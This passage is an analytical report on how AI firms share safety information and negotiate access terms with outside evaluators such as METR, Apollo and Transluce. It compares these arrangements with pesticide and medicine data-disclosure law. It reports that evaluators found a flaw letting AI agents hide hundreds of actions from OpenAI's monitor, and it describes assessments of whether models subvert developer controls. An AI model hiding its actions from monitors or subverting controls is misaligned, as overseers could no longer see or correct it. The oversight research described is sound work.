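Unlike the one-off cross-tests between two firms, the Frontier Model Forum is a standing body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The founders and some philanthropists set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research, a contribution similar to those firms later made to the Alignment Project. In March 2025 the forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats and worrying new abilities.

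This is probably the closest that rivals have come to a permanent exchange of safety information, but it mostly covers dangers. News that criminals have found a way round a certain kind of safeguard helps every member, and the member who shares it loses very little. The agreement doesn't oblige members to share a better way of training a model to be honest, which might be worth a lot of money. Outsiders also can't tell how much information members have exchanged.

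Three of the members, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have recently gone further, or say they have. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) describes their joint work, which OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, as an escalation of the industry's safety efforts. Chris Lehane, the OpenAI policy chief who disclosed it, compared it with aviation, where competitors have cooperated on safety for decades (Kitson, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, 2026).

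Lehane did not make clear whether the three firms were exchanging research methods, drafts of a joint position on regulation, or something else. He disclosed the work at a Washington briefing where he was also explaining which bills OpenAI supported, so he had reason to make it sound substantial. The comparison with aviation is also flattering, because airlines and manufacturers cooperate under regulators with legal powers, while the AI firms were cooperating without any such oversight.

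The economic models predict that firms of similar strength will cooperate with each other before including weaker ones, and the choice of partners is some evidence for this. OpenAI and Anthropic worked together first, and Google joined later, while xAI and Meta have apparently been left out. But these three firms also publish far more safety research than the others, so they may have chosen each other because they had the most to discuss.

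### What firms agreed to, and on what terms

Between them, these arrangements touched on all four demands.

| Demand | What firms agreed to | What they kept |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Money and computing power for the Alignment Project and the forum's research fund | Their newest models, and the research that depends on them |
| Access | Government tests before release, often with safeguards reduced, and one round of tests by a rival on released models | Training methods and data, and the right to stop taking part |
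| Confidential reporting | Safety reports to the EU's AI Office, and warnings to other members of the forum | Control over any public version, and methods that would help a rival |
| Publication | The results of the cross-tests | Nearly everything else |

Firms became less forthcoming as the audience widened. They were much more willing to show a dangerous version of a model to a few officials than to publish a routine document about their data. xAI is the best evidence for this, since it agreed to federal testing and European safety reporting while suing to avoid publishing a summary of its data. Comparing one firm's responses at least rules out the explanation that more secretive companies happened to face demands for wider disclosure.

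No government has yet demanded that firms publish their alignment methods, so the table contains no evidence of how they would respond. It also contains little evidence about compulsion, because everything in it except the law behind the European code was an invitation. The firms that accepted presumably expected to lose little by doing so.

The main thing governments gave up was control. Firms had a large say in which models outsiders saw and when, and the public got few of the results. Firms also gained publicity, a friendly contact in government and perhaps a better chance of selling to it. These terms may be acceptable for tests of dangerous abilities, where a small number of officials can act on what they learn, but they suit alignment research poorly because it improves when many people can check a result and build on it.

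Some firms have since offered more under political pressure. The six companies that signed the White House's September accord on AI safety agreed in December to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. ITPro reported that OpenAI had already promised its four outside evaluators access to source code, training data and the staff responsible for the work. That is far more access than any firm is known to have given the Alignment Project.

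## The dispute over outside evaluators inside the labs, autumn 2026

Government testers mostly examine finished or nearly finished models. Evaluators embedded in a lab see far more, including much of what the developer most wants to keep from its rivals. From the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic negotiated with a few research organisations over how much the outsiders could see and publish. The results are the most direct evidence of how firms behave when a safety inquiry involves trade secrets, because the firms had to write their concerns into contract terms.

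### OpenAI's terms before the promises

OpenAI entered the dispute with the veto over outside testers' results that it had described to the Future of Life Institute in 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the testers' contracts, which required OpenAI's written approval for research papers and treated anything that testers produced with an unreleased model as confidential. In one extract, the general duty of confidence ends after two years, but testers must protect trade secrets for as long as the information remains secret. OpenAI offered to pay every tester, whatever the results.

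Under these contracts, a model counted as unreleased if it was not yet public on the proposed date of publication. Testers could hope to write about a model once OpenAI released it, but a model used only inside OpenAI could stay secret indefinitely. OpenAI describes its review as a check for confidentiality and accuracy. It approved several reports, including one on GPT-5 by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, but outsiders had little way of knowing whether it had rejected others.

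In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave outsiders much more access. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two could use internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. OpenAI told them it had since fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

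OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could black out parts of the summary, and if it did, the evaluators weren't free to say so. Security was a sound reason to hold back details, but it doesn't explain this restriction on the evaluators.

METR and Redwood also investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI. The original plan was for two days on site, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), but this grew to six days over three visits. The researchers got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they pointed out gaps in the data.

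Three researchers could not read all this material themselves. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recounts that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. So a short visit can weaken an inquiry even if the firm hides nothing. (Mother Jones is not a neutral observer, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

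OpenAI redacted non-public information from the incident report. METR and Redwood also edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. They also admitted that they did not want to deter developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents, and that this influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

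A firm's influence over a report therefore extends beyond its right to redact. An evaluator who hopes that firms will keep inviting outsiders may soften a sentence before any lawyer reads it, and that change would not appear in a list of redactions. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

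### September's promises

On 12 September, in the essay calling for the industry to slow down, Amodei committed Anthropic to bringing independent evaluators inside the company. He wrote that they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment, and offered evaluators "employee-like access". Days later, OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence".

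OpenAI also set out principles that, as Reuters summarises them, call for labs and assessors to agree on scope and access before testing starts. Assessors should disclose their methods and conflicts of interest and control their own findings, and labs should be able to protect sensitive information. Much of the later argument was about how to reconcile assessors' control of their findings with labs' protection of sensitive information. An assessor has only limited control over a finding if the lab can remove the evidence for it. Agreeing the scope in advance is ordinary good practice, but it also lets a lab exclude questions before testing starts.

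Later that month, Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty's staff would have access "comparable to an employee's", according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. They could observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, and talk directly to employees. The details were still being worked out.

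Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that Anthropic would pay for Faculty's work, and that Anthropic and Accenture each planned to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Anthropic acknowledged that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Accenture is also free to evaluate other developers. If it worked inside several of them, it would learn a lot about which practices are normal, but it would also have several clients it didn't want to offend.

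In late September, Trump and the heads of leading AI firms signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". The firms publicly promised four safety measures, including independent evaluation. The accord did not specify how to carry out the evaluation, so evaluators had no terms to hold the firms to.

The evaluators had published their own minimum conditions that month in an open letter, which called for independent control of findings, broad access to the labs and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. The AI Evaluator Forum also publishes an older standard, AEF-1, which METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes as covering the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. METR's own staff contributed to the standard.

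Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, wanted more than independent evaluators. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argued that it was too early to talk of verifying and auditing, because firms don't usually make structured claims about safety that an outsider could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control.

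Publishing an evaluator's conclusions without the evidence does much more harm in alignment than it would in a more mature field. A financial auditor can keep a company's books private because investors know from accounting rules roughly what a clean audit means. Alignment has no such rules, so two competent evaluators could look at the same records and disagree. Readers who see only the conclusion can't tell whether they would have drawn it themselves.

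### The October bargaining

In private talks, the companies offered less than they had promised publicly. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that people working inside one lab would carry its secrets to another. Proposed precautions included having lab employees observe the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

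The fear is reasonable, although developers already run the same risk whenever one of their own researchers leaves. The precautions would have drawbacks, because employees may be less frank with an evaluator if a colleague is listening, and few organisations have the skills to do this work. METR later made arrangements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any ban on working at two labs presumably applies only to individuals.

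Both firms disputed parts of this account. OpenAI told Reuters that it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. The summer's review of its monitoring system had evidently been an exception. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators.

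A right to redact confidential information can amount to a veto if "confidential" is defined broadly enough. Reuters saw a contract that let a lab block the publication of confidential information, but did not identify the lab that wrote it. Under the definition in OpenAI's 2025 contracts, every output of an unreleased model would be confidential, and so would most of what an embedded evaluator could discover before a launch.

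Anthropic's position softened quickly. One source told Reuters that the company's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October, five days before the article appeared. The article therefore can't have caused the first change, but reporters' questions or the evaluators' public letter might have. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

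The next day Anthropic announced its terms. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training. Evaluators would see this material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks. Anthropic was in effect offering review by trusted readers as a partial substitute for publication, roughly the arrangement Cotra had warned about.

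NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic could not veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it could require narrowly defined redactions. METR could publicly question these redactions without revealing the redacted material.

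Anthropic also planned to sort evaluators into three tiers:

1. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that was reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's risk report, started here.
2. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge publicly.
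3. Those in the third have employee-like access and similar publication rights to the second. METR was the only evaluator that Anthropic placed there.

This structure lets new evaluators earn trust and gives Anthropic time to learn whether they can keep secrets. It also makes promotion a reward that only Anthropic can grant. A first-tier evaluator needs Anthropic's approval both for its first report and for the access that would improve its next one.

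### What Anthropic took out

The public could soon judge how a redaction right worked in practice. On 5 November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for 11 weeks, or about 27 person-weeks, and held about 15 interviews. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had at most 18 working days on site between them, or less than four person-weeks.

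METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the aim as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

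Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the exact causes of the speedup were commercially sensitive, and that explaining them would also show others how to go faster, increasing the danger METR was worried about.

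This is an almost pure case of capability spillover, and outsiders cannot tell the two reasons apart because both would lead to the same redactions. The subject also makes this case unusually hard, because nearly everything that explains why a developer is improving quickly would help a competitor. Researchers studying whether a model lies to its users could probably publish much more of their evidence.

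Anthropic did allow some awkward conclusions to be published. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The finding about the threshold is better evidence of METR's independence than the estimate of a twofold speedup, because Anthropic was preparing to list its shares and some investors would have welcomed news that its models were improving faster, even if that news conflicted with its chief executive's call for a slowdown.

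Access to unreleased models changed METR's result too. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model gave a speedup of 1.7 times. METR estimated 1.9 on the same kind of measure and attributed the difference to data from newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. The gap is well within METR's margin of error, but a rule against publishing anything about such models would have left the public with the older figure.

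McCandlish described this project as separate from Anthropic's September commitment because it had begun well before that commitment. The reports therefore show how Anthropic uses a redaction right, but they are not yet a full test of the access it announced in October.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own arrangements for outside evaluation on 16 November. Apollo Research would examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, would review the company's alignment tests. Goodfire, an interpretability developer, would study what happens inside models as OpenAI trains them.

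The terms come from several accounts, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the most detailed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements at length, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports further limits on Apollo's work. A dash in the table marks an unconfirmed term, so the evaluator may still have the right.

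| Term | Apollo Research at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI | Faculty at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four months | — | Six weeks from early December | — | — |
| Approval of the evaluator's staff | — | — | OpenAI approves each person | — | — |
| Access to models and records | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for agreed claims and periods | Saved versions and records from one large training run | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, and selected alignment tests | Internal workings of models, and training runs | "Comparable to an employee's", details unsettled in September |
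| Unreleased models | Access to some | — | Access to at least one, but no publishing on internal-only models | Access to internal models | Can watch models in training |
| Access to employees | Those OpenAI authorises, though Apollo can suggest others | — | Those OpenAI approves | — | Direct conversations |
| Payment | — | None for risk assessments | None, but OpenAI covers computing and equipment | — | Anthropic pays |
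| Redaction | OpenAI may request it, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | — | OpenAI may request it for non-public information | — | Anthropic reserves approval of reports by new evaluators |
| Attestation | Needed for some facts learned from staff | — | — | — | — |
| Disputes | — | — | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee | — | — |

Apollo's contract allows the most time. Six people working full time for four months would do about 100 weeks of work, nearly four times as much as METR did for its November report on Anthropic. But OpenAI and Apollo agreed in advance on four claims for Apollo to assess: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' controls, that tough tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. Apollo can dispute each claim, but a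 danger that none of them covers would fall outside the assessment.

METR has more freedom to choose its questions, but within a narrower area. Its first assessment covers a single training run, for which it can set its own priorities and design its own experiments. It also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring again. OpenAI conceded in a footnote quoted by Mother Jones that the work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. METR takes no payment for risk assessments, though developers it has worked with, including OpenAI, have given it free use of their models.

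Apollo's terms also require an attestation, a formal statement by the developer confirming a fact that an outside evaluator could not otherwise publish. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if it finds independent proof, such as system logs, or OpenAI attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't publish the engineer's story. This protects OpenAI against rumours and honest mistakes, but it also gives the company control over testimony, which may be the only evidence of something that nobody wrote down.

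Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce can publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce will also have at least one internal-only model to study, but it cannot publish anything about that model. This ban is stricter than asking OpenAI to redact particular secrets, because it covers even results that would reveal nothing about how the model works. The ban matters more than it would have a few years ago, because OpenAI's staff use models that the public may never see.

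Disagreements go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, a body of the OpenAI Foundation's board that Transluce describes as independent. Transluce can also take concerns directly to the committee, which will receive the unredacted report. This is a form of tiered disclosure, in which different readers see different amounts of the same evidence. Apart from the evaluators, everyone who sees all of it belongs to OpenAI or its parent foundation.

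Goodfire's work is the closest to alignment research and probably the furthest from public oversight. Its researchers will help to monitor and debug training and will share their findings mainly with OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal doesn't suggest that Goodfire depends on OpenAI, but it is still odd for a company to give an impartial assessment of a potential buyer.

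### Is this employee-like access?

In its announcement, dated three days before OpenAI's, Transluce described the access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Critics quickly pointed out that in September Altman had promised comparable access.

In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors had very narrow remits and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She argued that such conversations help evaluators find their own blind spots. None of the four could read Slack, where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. An outsider who can read internal messages may learn about a problem that nobody thought to mention in an interview.

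If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A worried engineer would therefore have to accept their employer finding out. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in knowing who is discussing its secrets with outsiders, but this rule is most likely to deter the employees with the most awkward things to report.

Mother Jones objects that OpenAI can set different terms for each assessor and have the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. It contrasts this with METR's October proposal, under which evaluators would ideally have access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

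OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learns. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and can seek formal statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was opening some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it chose because they mattered most for assessing important safety claims.

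The case for limiting access has some merit, because an evaluator checking whether a set of alignment tests works doesn't need every message on Slack, and wider access increases the risk of theft. The terms have also improved since 2025, when testers needed OpenAI's written approval to publish. Now Apollo and Transluce can at least tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details.

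The claim that no standard exists is weaker. It may be true of embedded evaluations, but AEF-1 already covered the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations in general. Transluce plans to use AEF-1 to document the conditions it worked under. Although OpenAI lacked an agreed standard, it did have proposals for one. METR had published its own proposals a month before OpenAI's announcement, and the September letter had set out minimum conditions before that.

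The evaluators came closest to the letter's standard on control of their findings. Apollo and Transluce write their own conclusions, and METR has done so at Anthropic, though all three accepted limits on the evidence they can publish. They are further from having broad access. METR has most of it at Anthropic, though it can't see model architecture there. OpenAI's assessors have only the access they need for agreed tasks.

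Protection from retaliation is the least developed safeguard. Transluce has a route for complaints, but its published terms don't guarantee that it won't lose future work over an unwelcome report. OpenAI could punish a harsh report on the pilot by never settling the details of the larger study planned for 2027, and it wouldn't have to give a reason.

Mowshowitz argues that people should welcome the agreements, since OpenAI made them voluntarily, but also recognise that they fall short of Altman's September pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge. The accord's commitments were much easier to keep because they left the method of evaluation open.

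### The firms still choose

These agreements fall short of public oversight because OpenAI and Anthropic chose their evaluators and could refuse any term they disliked. The firms could also have walked away, though they would have lost some public trust in the months after the Hugging Face incident. The agreements are good evidence of what two firms will concede under public pressure to organisations they already know. They are much weaker evidence of what the same firms would concede to an agency they hadn't chosen, and almost no evidence about developers that have made no such arrangements.

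A public body with legal powers might get more access than these evaluators did, because a firm couldn't threaten to stop inviting it. But it might equally get less candid answers, because staff who would talk freely to a researcher might want a lawyer present when a government official asked the same question.

In the bargaining, the firms were most flexible about what assessors could say. Anthropic gave up its demand for editorial control over METR within about ten days, and OpenAI allowed assessors to disclose the effect of redactions that had been secret in its summer pilot. Both firms kept the power to remove the evidence itself. For a public programme, the harder negotiation would probably be over that evidence and who outside the company could read the unredacted version.

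## Pesticides, medicines and chemicals: firms that must hand over proprietary data

Makers of pesticides, medicines and industrial chemicals generally have to give a public body safety data on a product before they can sell it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic could have ended their talks with evaluators. AI offers very little evidence of how firms behave when disclosure is compulsory, but these manufacturers' record helps to show it, because they have had decades to find out what they can refuse, delay or charge for.

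### Pesticides: relying on a rival's tests

The pesticide law at issue in *Monsanto*, the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), makes registration depend on tests of a product's effects on health and the environment. A second company that wants to sell the same chemical can repeat the tests or cite the first company's. According to the EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual*, the company that paid for the tests has two kinds of protection:

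- Exclusive use: for ten years after the EPA registers a new active ingredient, nobody else can rely on the supporting data without the owner's written permission. The owner can earn up to three more years by registering the chemical for minor uses.
- Data compensation: for fifteen years after a company submits a study, others can rely on it once any exclusive use has ended, but must first offer to pay.

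After that, the data are free to cite, as published articles and government studies are from the start. A company that pays for a study jointly with the government may still be able to claim compensation for its part, which could be a useful precedent for jointly funded alignment research.

The newcomer certifies that it has offered to pay for the data, and can start selling once the EPA registers its product. The EPA doesn't set the price or wait for the companies to agree on one. If they can't agree, either can demand binding arbitration, and a court can overturn the result only for fraud, misrepresentation or other misconduct. A newcomer that doesn't pay can lose its registration, and a data owner that refuses to take part in the process can lose its right to payment.

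*Determining Compensation for Subsequent Use of Test Data Under FIFRA*, a 1986 article in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*, describes how Congress's first attempt at these rules, in 1972, failed. The 1972 law let companies mark their data as trade secrets, and the EPA couldn't then use that data to assess a rival's application. The EPA argued that safety data didn't qualify, but the courts defined trade secrets so broadly that little data was left to share. The EPA was also supposed to settle disputes over payment, but one of its officials told Congress in 1977, "We frankly don't know how to do it."

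In 1978 Congress removed trade secret protection from most pesticide health and safety data and let arbitrators set the price of using it. The large manufacturers got ten years of exclusive use in return, partly because they had agreed to share the cost of "defensive data", which comes from new tests that the EPA demands for pesticides already on sale. Companies that receive such a demand can run the tests jointly and go to arbitration if they can't agree how to divide the cost.

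The manufacturers sued anyway. In *Mobay Chemical Corp. v. Costle* (1981), in the US District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania, the chemical company Mobay claimed that the new rules made pesticide research "unprofitable and impractical", since rivals could register products using its data. The Supreme Court upheld the sharing of data submitted under the 1978 rules in *Monsanto* (1984). It upheld the arbitration system in 1985, thirteen years after the first law.

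Mobay's prediction was at least exaggerated. Its parent company, Bayer, brought imidacloprid to the American market in the 1990s, and it became one of the world's best-selling insecticides. But nobody can count the pesticides that companies would have developed under more generous rules, so sharing data may still have discouraged some development.

### What two arbitrators' awards came to

The law doesn't tell arbitrators how to calculate compensation. Companies that invent pesticides want to be paid what the data are worth to a newcomer, which gets to market years earlier by using them. Newcomers, which are mostly smaller, want to pay only a share of what the tests cost.

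The difference can be enormous. In 1983 arbitrators decided what PPG Industries owed Stauffer Chemical for data on butylate, a weedkiller for maize on which Stauffer's patent had expired. Stauffer had spent $2.93 million, in 1983 dollars, on the tests that counted. The arbitrators made PPG pay half, plus 15 cents for every pound of butylate it sold over ten years, because using the data had let it enter the market about five years early. They expected PPG to sell 47.25 million pounds in the first five years. If it sold the same amount in the next five, the bill before inflation would be:

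| Part of the award | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Half the cost of the tests | $2,930,000 ÷ 2 | $1,465,000 |
| Royalty, 1983–1987 | 47,250,000 × $0.15 | $7,087,500 |
| Royalty, 1988–1992 | 47,250,000 × $0.15 | $7,087,500 |
| Total | | $15,640,000 |

PPG would therefore pay more than ten times its equal share of the testing costs and more than five times what Stauffer had spent on the tests. The 1986 article argues that the arbitrators got this wrong. Congress wanted to help small companies enter the market, and the Justice Department had warned that high compensation could price them out and in effect extend expired patents.

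PPG made a similar argument in court and lost. In *PPG Industries, Inc. v. Stauffer Chemical Co* (1986), a judge of the US District Court for the District of Columbia noted that in 1978 Congress had deleted the word "reasonable" and the reference to the cost of producing the data. He concluded that Congress had deliberately left arbitrators free to choose their own method. PPG's separate claim that Stauffer had misrepresented evidence was still undecided.

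A later panel based compensation on the cost of the studies instead. Griffin had cited 118 studies by the Danish company Cheminova to register products containing the insecticide malathion. The arbitrators adjusted the studies' costs for inflation, divided them almost equally, and ordered Griffin to pay $13,264,090. Griffin had asked to pay less because of its smaller market share, but the panel reasoned that Griffin had an equal opportunity to compete. If Griffin had held a tenth of the market, splitting the roughly $26.5 million total according to market share would have reduced its payment to about $2.65 million.

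Griffin then refused to pay, arguing that courts had no power to enforce the award. The US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *Cheminova A/S v. Griffin L.L.C* (2002) that they did. The arbitration had taken about eighteen months, and Griffin had been selling malathion since 1998. The system let Griffin enter the market quickly but made Cheminova wait years for its money.

A third case shows how companies can avoid paying for data. The law firm Taft's *Sixth Circuit Limits Contractual Recovery of FIFRA "Data Compensation" Costs* describes how Albaugh, a distributor of the weedkiller atrazine, couldn't agree with Syngenta on a price for Syngenta's data. Albaugh instead sold atrazine under another company's registration, Drexel's, and promised to pay half of Drexel's future data costs. When Drexel billed it for $750,000, Albaugh ended the contract and stopped importing atrazine.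 It had already been thinking of leaving the business, so the bill may only have made it leave sooner.

Whether compensation is based on value or cost would probably matter even more to an AI developer than it did to Stauffer. If a training method cost $2 million to develop but put its owner a year ahead, half that cost would be poor compensation for losing the lead. But a smaller developer might be unable to pay a price that reflected the lead.

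### What outsiders can read

Once the EPA has registered a pesticide, the public is entitled to see the safety and efficacy studies. The EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual* lists what companies can still keep secret, chiefly how they make the product and control its quality, and the identity and amounts of inert ingredients (those that don't kill the pest). Companies must put this information in a separate attachment at the back of each study. For pesticidal substances produced by genetically modified plants, a company must also explain each secrecy claim at the time it makes the claim, or the EPA stops reviewing the application.

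The law also restricts multinational producers' access to the data, because a competitor could use an American study to get a pesticide approved in a country that doesn't require compensation. Anyone who requests the data must sign the EPA's *Affirmation of Non-Multinational Status* (2026), which states that they don't work for a company selling pesticides abroad and won't pass the data to one. Multinationals can see certain summaries, or read the full data without copying them. A ban on copying wouldn't protect an alignment method that a competitor could understand and remember after one reading.

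### Medicines: reporting the results of trials

American law also requires companies, universities and others who run clinical trials of medicines and medical devices to register most of them on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov. They must normally post the results within a year of the last measurement of the trial's main outcome. Early safety trials, known as Phase 1, are exempt. A company can delay posting results if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hasn't yet approved the product, which partly protects its commercial interest in secrecy until it can start selling.

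Congress passed the law in 2007, but it was unclear exactly which trials it covered until new rules took effect in 2017. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked every trial they could identify as due under those rules by 16 September 2019, leaving out those with permission to delay. Of 4,209 trials, 1,722 (40.9 per cent) had reported on time, 964 had reported late and 1,523 had not reported. The share that complied had stopped improving in July 2018.

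Companies did better than universities and other non-commercial organisations outside the US government. Their odds of reporting on time were about three times as high, after allowing for differences such as the type of trial and the sponsor's experience. If a university reported 30 per cent of its trials on time, a similar company would report about 57 per cent. The US government did worst, reporting 31.4 per cent of the trials it sponsored on time. Organisations with many registered trials did far better than those with few, probably because they had staff whose job was to file the results.

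Commercial secrecy can't be the main reason for the missing results, because the organisations with the most to sell were the most likely to report. It may still explain some of them. Overdue results were more likely to stay missing if a company had run the trial, as we would expect if companies filed routine results promptly but deliberately held back a few. DeVito and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and they measured only whether results were posted, not their quality.

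The FDA could fine an offender more than $10,000 a day for each trial that missed the deadline. DeVito and colleagues estimated that it could have collected over $4 billion by September 2019, but they found no record of any fines. Compliance with European rules on reporting trials was similar, at 49.5 per cent in 2018.

In March 2026 the FDA (2026) wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials that appeared to be missing required results. It had found no results for 29.6 per cent of the trials that the law very probably covered, compared with 36.2 per cent in the 2019 study. Some of that improvement may come from differences in how the two studies chose their trials. *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the FDA's list of enforcement notices showed no fines in the previous five years.

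Marty Makary, then head of the FDA, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Two lawyers who advise companies told Al-Faruque that busy researchers often don't know they have to post results, or forget the deadline. Both explanations are probably true of some trials. Reminders should work on people who forgot, so the number who post results after the March letters might show how common forgetting is. But a company that had hidden a bad result might also post it once it knew the FDA was looking.

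### Publishing the reports behind a medicine

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the European Union, publishes online the clinical reports that companies submit when they apply to sell a medicine. It does this under Policy 0070, adopted in 2014. The reports can run to thousands of pages and include the trial's plan and statistical methods.

A company can't prevent publication by withholding the reports, because it has already submitted them to get approval. But it prepares the public version and proposes redactions. It removes details that could identify patients, and can ask to remove commercially confidential information. The policy defines this as unpublished information whose disclosure may undermine the company's legitimate economic interest. The company has to justify each commercial redaction, and the EMA decides whether to accept it. The agency says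 it rejected most of the commercial redactions companies proposed in the first year of publication. Under SB 53, by contrast, no official has to approve a developer's redactions.

Anyone who registers and accepts the conditions can view the reports on screen, and people who also identify themselves can download them for non-commercial research. Nobody may use the reports to apply for approval of a competing medicine, and European law separately bars rivals from relying on the original company's data for some years.

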